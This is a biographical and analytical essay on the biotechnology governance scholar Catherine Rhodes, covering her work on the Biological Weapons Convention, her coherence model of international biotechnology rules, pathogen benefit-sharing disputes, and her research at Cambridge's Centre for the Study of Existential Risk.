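# Catherine Rhodes: from biotechnology governance research to leading Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

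## Training in international relations and biological arms control at Bradford, to 2008

Catherine Rhodes is a British scholar of international relations who studies the rules that states make for biology and biotechnology. She took her doctorate at the University of Bradford, worked at the University of Manchester from 2008 to 2015, and in 2016 joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge centre that studies threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. According to the centre's profile *Catherine Rhodes*, she was its executive director from 2019 to 2021 and has been an affiliate since.

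According to the same profile, she is interested in how risks from technologies combine with risks from governance, or from the lack of it. She came to that subject through a weapons treaty.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the terms around it

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. A state that joins agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types or in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, or the weapons and equipment to deliver them. Rhodes sets out the other main provisions in *International Governance of Biotechnology* (2010), the book that grew out of her Bradford work. Member states may not transfer such material to anyone else, and they must take measures at home to carry out the ban. They may refer a suspected breach to the UN Security Council. They also agree to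 exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology as fully as possible.

Under the Convention, whether an organism may be kept depends on the purpose, and there is no list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a state that keeps the same bacteria to fill a warhead is in breach. Because the ban is based on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, and the member states have repeatedly affirmed at their review conferences that it extends to genetic engineering. But this also makes compliance hard to judge from outside, because a fermenter and a freezer of pathogens look much the same whatever their owner intends.

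The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, although states spent much of the 1990s investigating and negotiating one. Rhodes calls this a significant weakness, partly because peaceful and hostile uses of biology are so difficult to tell apart and partly because suspicion can undermine an arms control agreement. A government that believes its rival is cheating, and cannot check, has a motive to cheat as well.

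The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Its members must declare their stockpiles and production facilities to a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check the declarations on routine visits. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for a challenge inspection. Toxic chemicals also have many peaceful uses, and the chemical treaty, like the biological one, defines its ban by purpose, so the overlap between civilian and military uses cannot by itself explain why the biological treaty has no inspectors. However, a stock of chemicals is easier to count than a culture that can regrow from a single vial. Verification was still unresolved while Rhodes was at Bradford. The Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006)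 included an article on it by Trevor Findlay, subtitled "Last Gasp or Signs of Life?"

Dual-use research is done for a beneficial purpose, but its results could also be used to do harm. In her book, Rhodes mentions the published genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which can help scientists understand a deadly disease but can also help someone who wants to recreate the virus. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, in an essay for Rorotoko on his book *Living Weapons*, writes that this overlap limits what verification can achieve, hinders civilian oversight and complicates any estimate of the threat.

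"Biosecurity" is a less settled term. Rhodes uses it broadly to mean protecting the life and health of humans, animals and plants from biological harm. In laboratories it means, more narrowly, preventing the theft or misuse of dangerous organisms. The choice of definition has political consequences because it determines which dangers belong to security policy. Koblentz (2010), in *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, traces how natural disease came onto the security agenda in the years when Rhodes was training. In 2004 a UN panel treated infectious disease and biological terrorism together as security challenges, and in 2006 the US National Security Strategy put pandemics in the same category as terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Whether naturally occurring disease is a security threat remained disputed.

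Governance includes every means by which people steer an activity, such as law, professional codes, the training of scientists, and outside monitoring. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), for example, is a non-governmental network that monitors how governments and others behave under the treaties against the hostile use of biology. Rhodes concentrates on what she calls international regulation, meaning written rules made between states and open to any state. The term covers binding treaties as well as voluntary standards, guidelines and codes, which some lawyers call "soft law" and others refuse to count as law.

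She includes the voluntary rules because states use both binding and voluntary rules to manage their relations, and the rules on animal disease support her reasoning. The World Organisation for Animal Health publishes voluntary codes, and a binding World Trade Organization agreement accepts the standards in them as legitimate grounds for restricting trade. An importing country can therefore rely on a voluntary standard when it turns away livestock.

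### The doctorate, the research posts and Malcolm Dando

Rhodes came to biotechnology governance from international relations. A Bradford Disarmament Research Centre project to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention funded her PhD. Public biographies give neither the title nor the year of her thesis and mention no earlier degree, but by early 2007 she was signing papers as "Dr" and working as a research assistant at the centre, part of Bradford's Department of Peace Studies. An author note carried by the bookseller Abbey's describes her as a research fellow at Bradford. It also lists, without dates, a visiting fellowship at the Brocher Foundation in Geneva and consultancy for a company called LG Ltd on a European Commission project about biotechnology regulation.

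Malcolm Dando wrote *Bioterrorism: What is the Real Threat?* (Dando 2005) for the Bradford project's series on science and technology. He also co-wrote the opening chapter of the BioWeapons Prevention Project's introductory reader. In August 2007, he and Rhodes published "The Biological Weapons Proliferation Threat: Past, Present and Future Assessments and Responses" in *Strategic Insights*, a journal of the US Naval Postgraduate School. CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, lists the article among her publications. The same issue included *Bioweapons, Proliferation, and the U.S. Anthrax Attack* (Cole 2007), about the attack that had done most to bring the subject to American attention.

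In her 2010 book, Rhodes cites Dando and others who see a long historical pattern of new science being put to hostile use. She writes that weapon makers generally look for an agent that hits a specific target, survives in the environment, infects easily and kills. Genetic engineering could improve an agent in each of these ways, making it more attractive to states and terrorist groups. She also lists concerns from the International Committee of the Red Cross, including harmless microbes made dangerous, undetected attacks that alter bodily functions, and agents aimed at people with particular genes.

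Rhodes's case is about potential harm, and she has firmer figures for the response to it. US government spending on biodefence rose from $568 million in 2001 to more than $8 billion in 2005, and the 2010 budget was still above $6 billion. The money paid for vaccines, treatments and detection devices, and much of the knowledge behind them is itself dual-use.

Rhodes and Dando continued to collaborate after she left Bradford. She wrote a chapter on the future governance of biotechnology for *Preventing Biological Threats*, a teaching volume that Dando and others edited in 2015, and both co-authored later Cambridge studies of emerging issues in bioengineering.

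### The four roles of regulation

The arms control project funded Rhodes's doctorate, but her January 2007 paper, *Four Key Roles for Regulation of Biotechnology* (Rhodes 2007), covers much more than weapons. It treats misuse as one of several problems arising from what she calls the biotechnology revolution, the rapid spread of genetic engineering and related techniques through medicine, farming and industry. Over eleven pages, the paper moves step by step from the need for regulation to the failings of existing rules. The 2010 book supplies much of the detail behind each step.

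She starts from the premise that biotechnology will do both good and harm, sometimes in the same field, and that people may misuse it on purpose. Crops engineered to resist insects can cut pesticide use, but they may also kill insects they were not meant to target or pass their new genes to other plants. Since every area has harms to avoid and benefits to promote, she concludes that the technology needs regulation, and that identifying and assessing risks must be a large part of that regulation.

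In the book, Rhodes answers the objection that nobody knows what the long-term effects will be by saying that regulators do not need to know. She argues that once a society has decided an outcome is unacceptable, it can act to prevent it without evidence that it is coming. Her example is a genetically enhanced warfare agent, and the argument is convincing there because hardly anyone defends such an agent. It is less helpful for modified crops, because governments disagree about which outcomes are acceptable and the size of a risk affects how much benefit is worth giving up to avoid it.

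Rhodes then argues for international regulation. She accepts that local, national and regional rules are valuable, but points out that if one country controls an application strictly, the work can move to a country that does not, and the consequences may still affect the first country. She takes an example from another author, Murphy, on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. A state may regulate carefully to stop animal viruses from crossing into humans, but if its neighbours do nothing, a virus can emerge there and arrive with a traveller.

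Arms control adds another reason, because states will limit their own capabilities only if they have some assurance that others are doing the same, and no national law can provide that assurance. This is the verification problem again, and probably the clearest link between the paper and the project that had supported her.

Rhodes also argues that the benefits of biotechnology may never reach the people who most need them. An estimated 90 per cent of health research and development takes place in developed countries, which have about a fifth of the world's people, and companies have little incentive to work on tropical diseases when the patients cannot pay. Similarly, most work in agricultural biotechnology has gone into crops grown in the United States. Rhodes attributes this to the unequal world in which the technology arrived rather than to the science itself, so regulation could do something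 about it.

She derives four roles from these premises: to promote benefits; to identify, assess and manage risks; to prevent or minimise negative impacts; and to promote capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and institutions they lack. The book applies all four to a genetically modified food.

- Promoting benefits would mean encouraging a food with improved nutritional value. Golden Rice, which carries a precursor of vitamin A, is the sort of product she has in mind.
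- Managing risks would mean finding out whether the changes to the food could affect human health and then keeping any danger within bounds, for example by setting a recommended daily intake.
- Preventing harm would mean ruling out the changes that are too dangerous to manage, such as the insertion of genetic material from a known source of allergens.
- Building capacity would mean helping countries to carry out risk assessments of their own.

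Risk management and harm prevention are similar, but they lead to different kinds of rules. Rhodes uses "risk" to mean the possibility of a bad outcome, which a regulator may accept under conditions. Harm prevention calls for a prohibition when the danger is too high. Capacity-building follows most directly from her concern with inequality, and the other three roles depend on it, because a government without trained assessors cannot judge a new food for itself. The World Health Organization noted in 2002 that many developing countries had no well-developed regulatory system for genetic technology. That year Zambia refused food aid containing genetically modified products, although part of its population faced starvation. Rhodes includes this refusal among cases of developing countries that did not want such products forced on them before their safety questions were answered.

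The four roles can conflict, and because the list does not rank them, someone has to decide how far each should yield. Patents are the clearest example. The biotechnology industry argues that nobody would invest in new crops without them, which appeals to the role of promoting benefits. But patents can also stop farmers from saving seed from one year to the next, a practice that keeps costs down in many developing countries.

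In the last step of the 2007 paper, Rhodes finds that the international regulations in force that affect biotechnology do not form a coherent set, which makes the four roles harder to fulfil. She defines coherence as the degree to which rules share purposes, principles, definitions and procedures, and so work together. Different bodies wrote the existing rules for different purposes, such as disarmament, trade, food safety and wildlife protection, and wrote some of them before modern biotechnology existed.

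Rhodes later explained the problems that incoherent rules cause. A government that does not know which of several rules applies cannot be sure of its own obligations or predict what other governments will do. Bodies with overlapping duties repeat each other's work. One agreement may appear to permit what another forbids. Where there are several procedures for settling disputes, a state can pick the one that suits its case. It can also take an argument over values to whichever organisation is most likely to favour its side, a tactic known as forum-shifting.

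Some of these problems come from confusion, and clearer drafting or better communication between organisations could reduce them. Forum-shifting is different, because a state that looks for a sympathetic organisation understands the rules well enough and benefits from the gaps between them. Rhodes acknowledges that international law is biased towards the interests of powerful states. Those states also have the most to lose from a more coherent system, and any plan to create one would need their consent.

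## Research on the international rules for biotechnology at Manchester, 2008 to 2015

In 2007, Rhodes claimed that the rules on biotechnology lack coherence. The full evidence for this claim appeared while she was at the University of Manchester's Institute for Science, Ethics and Innovation.

### The institute and its founders

Manchester announced the institute in October 2007. According to Academia Europaea's profile *John Harris*, it closed in 2016, when its director, the philosopher and bioethicist John Harris, and its chair, the geneticist John Sulston, both retired. Sulston had founded the Sanger Centre, directed it from 1992 to 2000 and led the British contribution to the draft human genome, according to the University of Manchester's *Obituary* (2018). He won a Nobel Prize in 2002.

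The two men launched the institute under the question in the title of the Science Media Centre's *Who Owns Science?*, and they were as interested in the commercial treatment of science as in its ethics. They called their field "science ethics", which the University of Manchester's *Science ethics institute to join Manchester's Faculty of Life Sciences* (2012) distinguishes from the more specific disciplines of bioethics and research ethics and justifies by the global reach of modern research. The announcement names six people at the institute, including Rhodes as one of two researchers.

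CRASSH lists three lines of work for her Manchester years: what scientific responsibility means at the global level, how international organisations get scientific advice, and how states govern genetic resources, which are plant, animal or microbial material valuable for its genes. The article "Global Scientific Responsibility" appeared in a Mexican journal in 2013. In *Lessons from the International Governance of Biotechnology*, Rhodes (2013) used case studies to draw lessons about international norms for people working on other technologies.

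Her main publication of the period was *International Governance of Biotechnology* (2010). It was the first book in a series that Harris and Sulston edited for Bloomsbury Academic, and every title was free to read online. In their preface, they call for detailed work on how ethical principles become law and regulation. Rhodes had already raised this question for legal readers in *Is the international regulation of biotechnology coherent?* (2009).

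### A model of coherent regulation

Rhodes begins by listing fifteen functions of international rules, drawn from the literature on international law. They include defining the rights and obligations of states, making their behaviour predictable, prohibiting certain acts and providing ways to resolve conflicts. Coherence matters to her because these functions depend on it.

To measure coherence, she examined sets of rules that were already well established as sets and extracted sixteen characteristics from them. She assesses these in four chapters, four at a time:

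- The first four concern aims and origins: a common primary purpose, common principles, a shared history, and a common identity, meaning that outsiders refer to the rules as one set.
- Four concern wording: references from one text to another, shared definitions, some identical provisions, and provisions that complement each other without contradiction.
- Another four concern machinery: a similar structure, common procedures for administration and review, common ways of enforcing rules and settling disputes, and equal strength, which includes legal status and the number of member states.
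- The last four concern scope: a single responsible organisation, no reliance on outside rules, a clear focus on one issue, and comprehensive coverage of it.

A coherent set need not have all sixteen, but she expects it to have most of them.

Her worked example is the Geneva Conventions, which protect people who take no part in a war or can no longer fight. They consist of four conventions from 1949 and three later protocols. Each convention covers a different group: wounded soldiers on land, wounded and shipwrecked forces at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. All four contain the same article on wars within a single country. They also share a core definition of a "grave breach", which includes torture and wilful killing. Individual conventions add to this definition. The one on prisoners, for instance, includes forcing a prisoner to serve in the enemy's forces. The International Committee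 of the Red Cross oversees all seven texts.

Rhodes searched the BBC News website in March 2010 to show that the public sees the Geneva Conventions as one set. "Geneva Conventions" returned more than 400 stories, and the full title of the first convention returned two. She found that two other sets, the rules for transporting dangerous goods and the three United Nations conventions on drugs, also fit the model closely.

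She then selected the rules to test by issue area. An area qualified if biotechnology has significant effects there and if states depend on each other too much to manage those effects alone. Seven areas met both conditions, and they contain thirty-seven regulations.

| Issue area | Regulations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 4 | Biological Weapons Convention, Chemical Weapons Convention |
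| Health and disease control | 13 | International Health Regulations, guidelines on the safety of modified foods |
| Environmental protection | 2 | Convention on Biological Diversity, Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety |
| Trade | 9 | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property, treaty on plant genetic resources |
| Drugs control | 5 | UN drugs conventions, World Anti-Doping Code |
| Development | 0 | Clauses within regulations from the other areas |
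| Social and ethical impacts | 4 | UN Declaration on Human Cloning |

### The result, and the case of an engineered bacterium

By Rhodes's count, the thirty-seven regulations fail twelve of the sixteen tests, and the other four results are unclear. Her summary table shows thirteen failures, probably because it counts "clear issue focus" as a failure, while her text discusses it less firmly. Fifteen organisations share responsibility for the rules. Ten of the regulations give no clear sign, in their texts or official documents, that they apply to biotechnology. Rhodes saw some improvement, as the organisations were starting to notice the connections between their rules.

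She concludes that the lack of coherence hampers thirteen of the fifteen functions and the four roles she had assigned to biotechnology regulation in 2007. The two exceptions are promoting peace, because peaceful ways to settle the disputes generally exist anyway, and realising values, because a state with more organisations to choose from may have more chances to promote its values.

Rhodes's simplest example is a government deciding whether to allow the export of a genetically engineered bacterium. It may not know whether to apply the rules on trade, disease control, arms control, dangerous goods or biodiversity, or some combination of them. She does not work through the example, but she describes the individual rules in enough detail for a reader to take it further.

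An official would first have to ask what the buyer wants the bacterium for, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids transfers that have no peaceful justification. If the organism can cause disease, international guidance on infectious substances covers how to pack and carry it. The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on living modified organisms, allows the importing country to restrict the shipment if it may threaten biodiversity. World Trade Organization agreements are meant to limit such barriers to those with a scientific justification. If the importing country also objects that the product would damage its farmers' livelihoods, the Protocol implies that it may refuse on socio-economic grounds, but the trade agreements may rule that out.

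The texts give the official little help in finding all this. Rhodes found no references in the arms control rules to any of the others, and none between the trade and environmental rules. If the bacterium is a medicine for humans, the Protocol excludes it when other agreements cover it, but does not name those agreements or specify whether environmental effects still count. The exporting government therefore cannot be sure which rules the importer will apply.

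However, a laboratory can follow most of these rules at once, for example by sending a culture for a peaceful purpose, in safe packaging, with an assessment of its environmental risks. A good checklist would solve much of the official's problem, but it would not help with the socio-economic objection, because governments disagree about how free a country should be to restrict trade.

The rules on human cloning contradict each other more plainly. The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights rejects reproductive cloning but appears to allow therapeutic cloning, which uses cloned embryos for medical purposes. Many states interpret the UN Declaration on Human Cloning as a ban on both. Both texts are declarations of principle, so a government can follow either one without breaking a treaty.

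### Remedies

Rhodes rejects scrapping the existing regulations and starting again, because many of them serve other useful purposes and new negotiations would probably leave biotechnology without international control for several years. She also rejects a single treaty on biotechnology because it would have to cover too many subjects. States might refuse to remove those subjects from existing treaties, in which case the new treaty would add to the overlap. Amending the existing rules is possible in the long run, but each has its own amendment procedure, and someone would have to coordinate them all.

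She prefers a framework of principles, which need not be legally binding. States would choose from principles they had already accepted elsewhere, decide which should have priority, and amend or add to the detailed rules accordingly. She reasons that conflicting rules tend to occur together with conflicting principles, although she says she has not established a causal link.

The difficulty with this remedy is the ranking, because states already disagree about, for example, when protecting biodiversity should take precedence over free trade. A framework that left such questions open would be easier to adopt but would give the official with the bacterium no more guidance than before. Rhodes admits that the task would be very difficult.

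More immediately, she proposes that the organisations cooperate. The World Intellectual Property Organization, for instance, gave the World Health Organization (WHO) information on patents relating to avian influenza, which the WHO used in a 2008 report on pandemic preparedness. Such cooperation depends on what member states will support. At a food security conference that year, governments could agree only on a brief statement about biofuels, although rising food prices made the matter urgent.

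### Whether the test is fair

The thirty-seven regulations could hardly have fitted the model. Each set that does fit it deals with one subject, and states developed its rules as a family. Rhodes assembled the biotechnology set herself from rules on disarmament, patents, sport and many other subjects, because each had some bearing on the technology. A set chosen this way would not have a single purpose, history and organisation, so several of the twelve failures result from the selection. Rhodes recognises the problem when she considers whether the set is self-contained, where she calls the argument circular and declines to give a verdict. The same objection applies to some of the characteristics she marks as failures.

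Whether regulations fit the model depends heavily on which ones are grouped together. The three UN drugs conventions fit it as a group, but the larger set of thirty-seven regulations that includes them does not.

Rhodes also judges her model sets of rules more leniently than the biotechnology rules. She counts uneven membership against the biotechnology rules, but finds that the Geneva Conventions set meets her test of equal strength, even though 194 states had joined the conventions by March 2010 and only 52 had joined the third protocol. The difference is partly justified, because the third protocol only adds a protective emblem, while the biotechnology set mixes binding treaties with voluntary guidelines.

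Her findings on wording are more convincing. Rhodes shows that the rules often define a modified organism differently, give opposite instructions or fail to refer to one another. Rules with different origins can still avoid these problems, and a reader can accept her findings without accepting the whole model.

It is harder to show that incoherence makes the regulations ineffective. Rhodes says that the individual regulations often do their jobs, and most of her examples concern what states might misunderstand or could exploit. She does not compare the results of coherent and incoherent sets of regulations. The drugs conventions are again a problem for her argument, because they meet the model's standards, yet she writes elsewhere in the book that there is a massive international trade in illicit drugs. That trade might be larger without the conventions, but their coherence has not been enough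 to stop it.

Some scholars see advantages in overlapping rules. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in a 2011 article on climate change that a loose group of agreements can be more flexible and adaptable than a single comprehensive regime. Some of Rhodes's own evidence supports this view. The voluntary animal health codes matter more because a trade agreement recognises them, and existing agreements stay in force while negotiations elsewhere stall.

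But the flexibility does not benefit everyone equally. Rhodes cites John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, who observed that forum-shifting is mainly a tactic of strong states and blocs, especially the United States and the European Union. A small government may struggle even to follow what fifteen organisations are doing. This inequality seems a better argument for reform than the score of twelve out of sixteen, and it fits Rhodes's concern with capacity-building.

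### Outbreaks, pathogens and scientific advice

In September 2009 Rhodes published an article in *Applied Biosafety* on Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, which investigators had traced to a laboratory site at Pirbright in Surrey. The title, as CRASSH gives it, refers to the "Consequences of Failure to Apply International Standards for Biosafety and Biosecurity". This failure differs from the one in the book, because more coherent rules do little good if a laboratory does not follow existing standards.

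Rhodes found a conflict between bodies of rules in the international dispute over influenza viruses. Her paper "Sovereign Wrongs" appeared in a journal volume for 2012, although CRASSH dates it to April 2013. She presented its argument in an online lecture for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). GCRI's *Catherine Rhodes Gives Online Lecture on Pathogenic Genetic Resources and Sovereign Rights* reports the talk and the discussion.

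The dispute began with the H5N1 bird flu outbreak. In 2006 and 2007 Indonesia claimed sovereign rights over the virus's genetic material and withdrew from the network through which countries send influenza samples to international centres for analysis. It objected that companies in rich countries were using such samples to make patented vaccines that poorer countries could not afford, and it could use its own samples to bargain.

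Indonesia relied on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which treats genetic resources as the property of the state where they occur and lets others have access in return for a share of the benefits. According to GCRI, Rhodes thought Indonesia's claim legally dubious, because the Convention might not apply to pathogens and withholding them might breach the International Health Regulations. The overlap between the environmental treaty and the health agreement led to an argument that took up time during an outbreak.

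Rhodes proposed treating pathogens under a modified form of "common heritage of mankind", a legal principle that states first applied to places such as the deep seabed and the moon. Any country could have access to the material, which would be managed internationally and used for everyone's benefit. She argued that pathogens differ from other genetic resources because they mutate quickly and spread easily, so people can die while countries negotiate terms. She therefore thought access to a virus should not depend on a deal about sharing benefits. She still wanted vaccines to be distributed more fairly, but as a separate obligation.

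Members of the audience understood why Indonesia had bargained. A poor country that hands over its samples unconditionally gives up its leverage and gets only a promise of vaccines in return. One participant raised the problem of free riders, countries that take a fair share of vaccines and contribute nothing. Rhodes replied that global health should come first regardless. Another participant wanted specific incentives for countries that supply samples. This was reasonable, because Rhodes's proposal offered a principle for sharing vaccines but no way to make manufacturers comply.

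Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, suggests such a means. Like Rhodes, he argues that tying access to benefits impedes science. He adds that the tie gives poorer countries little reliable leverage, because a manufacturer can often get the pathogen from another source. He proposes that governments impose the obligation to share benefits when they authorise a product for sale, without having to prove which sample the company used.

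The World Health Organization's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but in November 2026 they were still negotiating its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival proposals from the Africa Group and the European Union. The proposals differ on when the duty to share benefits should begin, but both keep access and benefits within one system of binding contracts, whereas Rhodes wanted to separate them.

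Her study of genetic resources also led to a book, *Governance of Genetic Resources* (2013). Its subtitle, "A Guide to Navigating the Complex Global Landscape", suggests a more practical aim than that of the 2010 model, which is to help people find their way through the existing rules. An April 2015 article extended the subject to synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms.

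In July 2014 Rhodes returned to the Biological Weapons Convention with a policy paper on what its members could learn from how other bodies review science and technology. Members need to know what new techniques make possible, but their review conferences take place only about every five years. Other agreements have permanent arrangements, such as the Convention on Biological Diversity's standing body for scientific and technical advice. Rhodes also wrote a chapter with Dando on options for a scientific advisory panel.

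The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends that the experts on such a body be able to offer advice without being asked, and that governments be able to change its tasks as the science changes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the member states had made progress on a science and technology mechanism, including its reporting schedule, but had only five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for the 2027 review conference.

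## Joining the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and research there, 2016 to 2018

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. It began hiring in earnest after winning grants in 2015. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reports that the centre grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016.

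Rhodes was one of the new researchers, and others worked on decision theory, population ethics and disaster law. She covered biological risk, the governance of biotechnology and the management of academic projects. The Centre badly needed managers, because most of its grants could not be used to hire administrative or communications staff. Its funding would end in September 2018 unless it received new grants.

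John Sulston, who had chaired the Manchester institute, was among the experts who visited the Centre in the year to August 2016, and his subjects there included biological risk.

Rhodes's titles in these years overlap. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says she was an academic project manager for the three years before she became executive director. She appeared at its 2018 conference as a senior research associate. By 30 November 2018 she was also deputy director, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Governing Biotechnology, From Avian Flu to Genetically-Modified Babies with Catherine Rhodes* (2018), which is the fullest record of her views from this period.

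In 2017 Rhodes gave a TEDx talk on what communities of any size can do about existential risks. CSER told its management board in late 2018 that she and her colleague Lalitha Sundaram coordinated a seminar series on models of emerging technologies. According to CSER, she also introduced the 2018 conference, which was about four difficulties for the field: evaluating its impact, finding evidence, setting its scope and communicating its results.

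Evidence about events that have never happened is hard to find. Systematically collecting expert judgement is one partial solution, which the Centre had already tried for biological engineering.

### The first bioengineering horizon scan

A horizon scan is a structured exercise in which experts propose, score and discuss emerging developments to find those that deserve early attention. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes the Centre's first scan of the field in detail. Rhodes was third among the paper's 29 authors.

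Twenty-seven people with expertise in academic research, industry, security and policy took part. Each submitted two to five issues that might substantially affect global society. To keep the proposals comparable, the organisers circulated an example framed at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research" was too broad, and a single symposium on a moratorium was too narrow. The changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger ability, was about right.

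After the organisers merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Participants scored each one anonymously from 1 to 1,000, considering how plausible and new it was and how much it might affect society over roughly the next 20 years. Some people mark more generously than others, so the organisers converted the scores into Z scores. They subtracted each participant's average from each of their scores, then divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that participant's scores were spread.

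The shortlist, based on average Z scores, came to 34 issues after participants kept two that would have been eliminated and added another. Two or three people then checked the evidence on each issue before the group met. Generally, none of them specialised in the issue or had proposed it.

At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, participants discussed each issue and then scored them again in private. They merged two of the top 20, which made room for the issue ranked 21st, and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they considered outside the field.

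Several of the final 20 concern the kind of rules Rhodes had studied at Manchester. The Nagoya Protocol, which supplements the benefit-sharing rules of the Convention on Biological Diversity, deals mainly with physical samples, but a researcher can now find a gene sequence in an online database and order the DNA from a commercial supplier without importing anything from the country where the organism lives.

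Another issue was the use of lists of names to control dangerous microbes. Such a list can restrict harmless relatives of a pathogen and miss an unfamiliar organism with similar properties. Wintle and colleagues recommend adding definitions based on the traits that make an organism dangerous.

The scan also covered military funding. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency put $110 million into synthetic biology in 2014, almost 60 per cent of that year's US funding for the field. Even defensive preparation for a rival's possible weapons can create the same capabilities at home and alarm the rival.

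The aim was to find neglected issues, so participants left out subjects that bioengineers already discussed widely, including the extreme risk from a small group with malicious intent. That is a large omission for a centre concerned with human extinction, and it means the list is not a ranking of the gravest dangers.

Agreement among the participants was also weak. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.150 in the first round. Wintle and colleagues call the agreement substantial, and it was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the median correlation between two participants' rankings was only 0.112. A different group might well have chosen a different 20. All the participants worked in Britain or the United States, and none were policymakers. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest adding contributors from elsewhere, particularly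 China.

The Centre wanted governments to use the results. Its policy brief, *Emerging opportunities and risks associated with biological engineering*, argues that the usual ways of bringing expertise into decisions are unstructured and open to bias. Sundaram presented the scan in Geneva on 6 December 2017, at a side event during the annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members. The event's agenda, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), lists Piers Millett, another of the scan's authors, as chair. According to CSER, Bonnie Wintle and Christian Boehm later took the scan to the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

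CSER reports high praise from academics and governance specialists, but names no decision that the scan changed. A side event reaches only the delegates who choose to attend. The invitation from the chemical weapons body is better evidence of demand. That body already had a standing arrangement for scientific advice, which Rhodes had wanted for the biological treaty in 2014. A follow-up scan appeared in 2020.

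### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

The main case in Rhodes's chapter *Scientific freedom and responsibility in a biosecurity context* (2018) was gain-of-function research, which was also the organisers' example of a well-framed issue. The chapter appeared in a book on the freedom of research that John Harris helped to produce.

In 2011 two groups of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science* on whether the H5N1 avian flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. They hoped to help health authorities recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Because the work had received US federal funding, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, reviewed the papers before publication. It accepted that the research was valuable for public health but recommended leaving out details it feared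 someone could use to cause harm.

In March 2012 the board examined revised versions of the two papers, along with unpublished epidemiological findings and a classified security briefing. It now judged that the papers did not appear to make misuse possible in the near term, and recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full and Fouchier's after further changes. Both appeared later that year.

Researchers in the field had meanwhile voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year, resuming them in early 2013. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In May 2016 the board recommended that a small subset of this work undergo an extra review before receiving funding.

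Over five years, American attention moved from finished papers to funding decisions. Rhodes favours this shift. She told the Future of Life Institute that by the time authors have submitted an article online, it is "probably already too late" to contain the risk. Late intervention also antagonises scientists, whose careers depend on publishing. The H5N1 researchers had permission for their experiments and then found they might not be allowed to report them.

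She attributes much of the shock to poor communication. Security specialists had been discussing for at least a decade whether some results were too dangerous to publish in full, but they had not explained this well to scientists. Some biologists also felt that the label "gain-of-function" misdescribed their work, since biologists often add functions to organisms without creating any security risk.

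Her chapter includes evidence that someone had foreseen the problem. In 2006 the World Health Organization published guidance on laboratory biosecurity that recommended ethical review before the publication of sensitive data. The guidance named studies of how H5N1 spreads as an area needing further ethical examination and international review. When the journals received the two papers five years later, no international system for such review was in place.

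Earlier review also has weaknesses. The H5N1 projects had already passed an approval process, so another form at the start would help only if the people filling it in and reading it knew what to look for. Funders had begun to ask applicants about the possible consequences of their research, but Rhodes questioned whether applicants had the information to answer. She wanted scientists to get more training in security issues throughout their careers, but admitted that university courses have little room for it.

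Rhodes also raised a problem that training would do less to solve. A harmful use may combine findings from unrelated fields, each pursued for good reasons, and a scientist who knows only one of those fields can hardly predict it. This seems a good reason to keep some review at later stages, when more of the surrounding research is visible.

Early review also depends on researchers being honest about their work. The interview took place the week a Chinese researcher claimed to have produced the first babies with edited genomes. Few facts were available, but Rhodes thought several safeguards had failed together, since his funders, government and even people in his laboratory apparently did not know what he was doing. She was more encouraged that other gene-editing scientists quickly condemned the work, and she expected such disapproval to deter others in the field.

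### Shared responsibility for research

The chapter divides scientists' responsibilities into internal and external ones. Internal responsibilities concern good practice within science, such as honest data, fair peer review and the proper treatment of human subjects, while external ones concern the effects of research on society. Rhodes argues that preventing misuse, which looks like an external duty, should also become part of what scientists regard as ordinary good practice.

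This is difficult because good practice includes publishing openly. Rhodes points to apparently contradictory advice on publishing sensitive results in a 2012 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The report accepts limits on openness for security, but also cites an earlier statement that restricting the flow of scientific information is highly unlikely to prevent misuse and might even encourage it.

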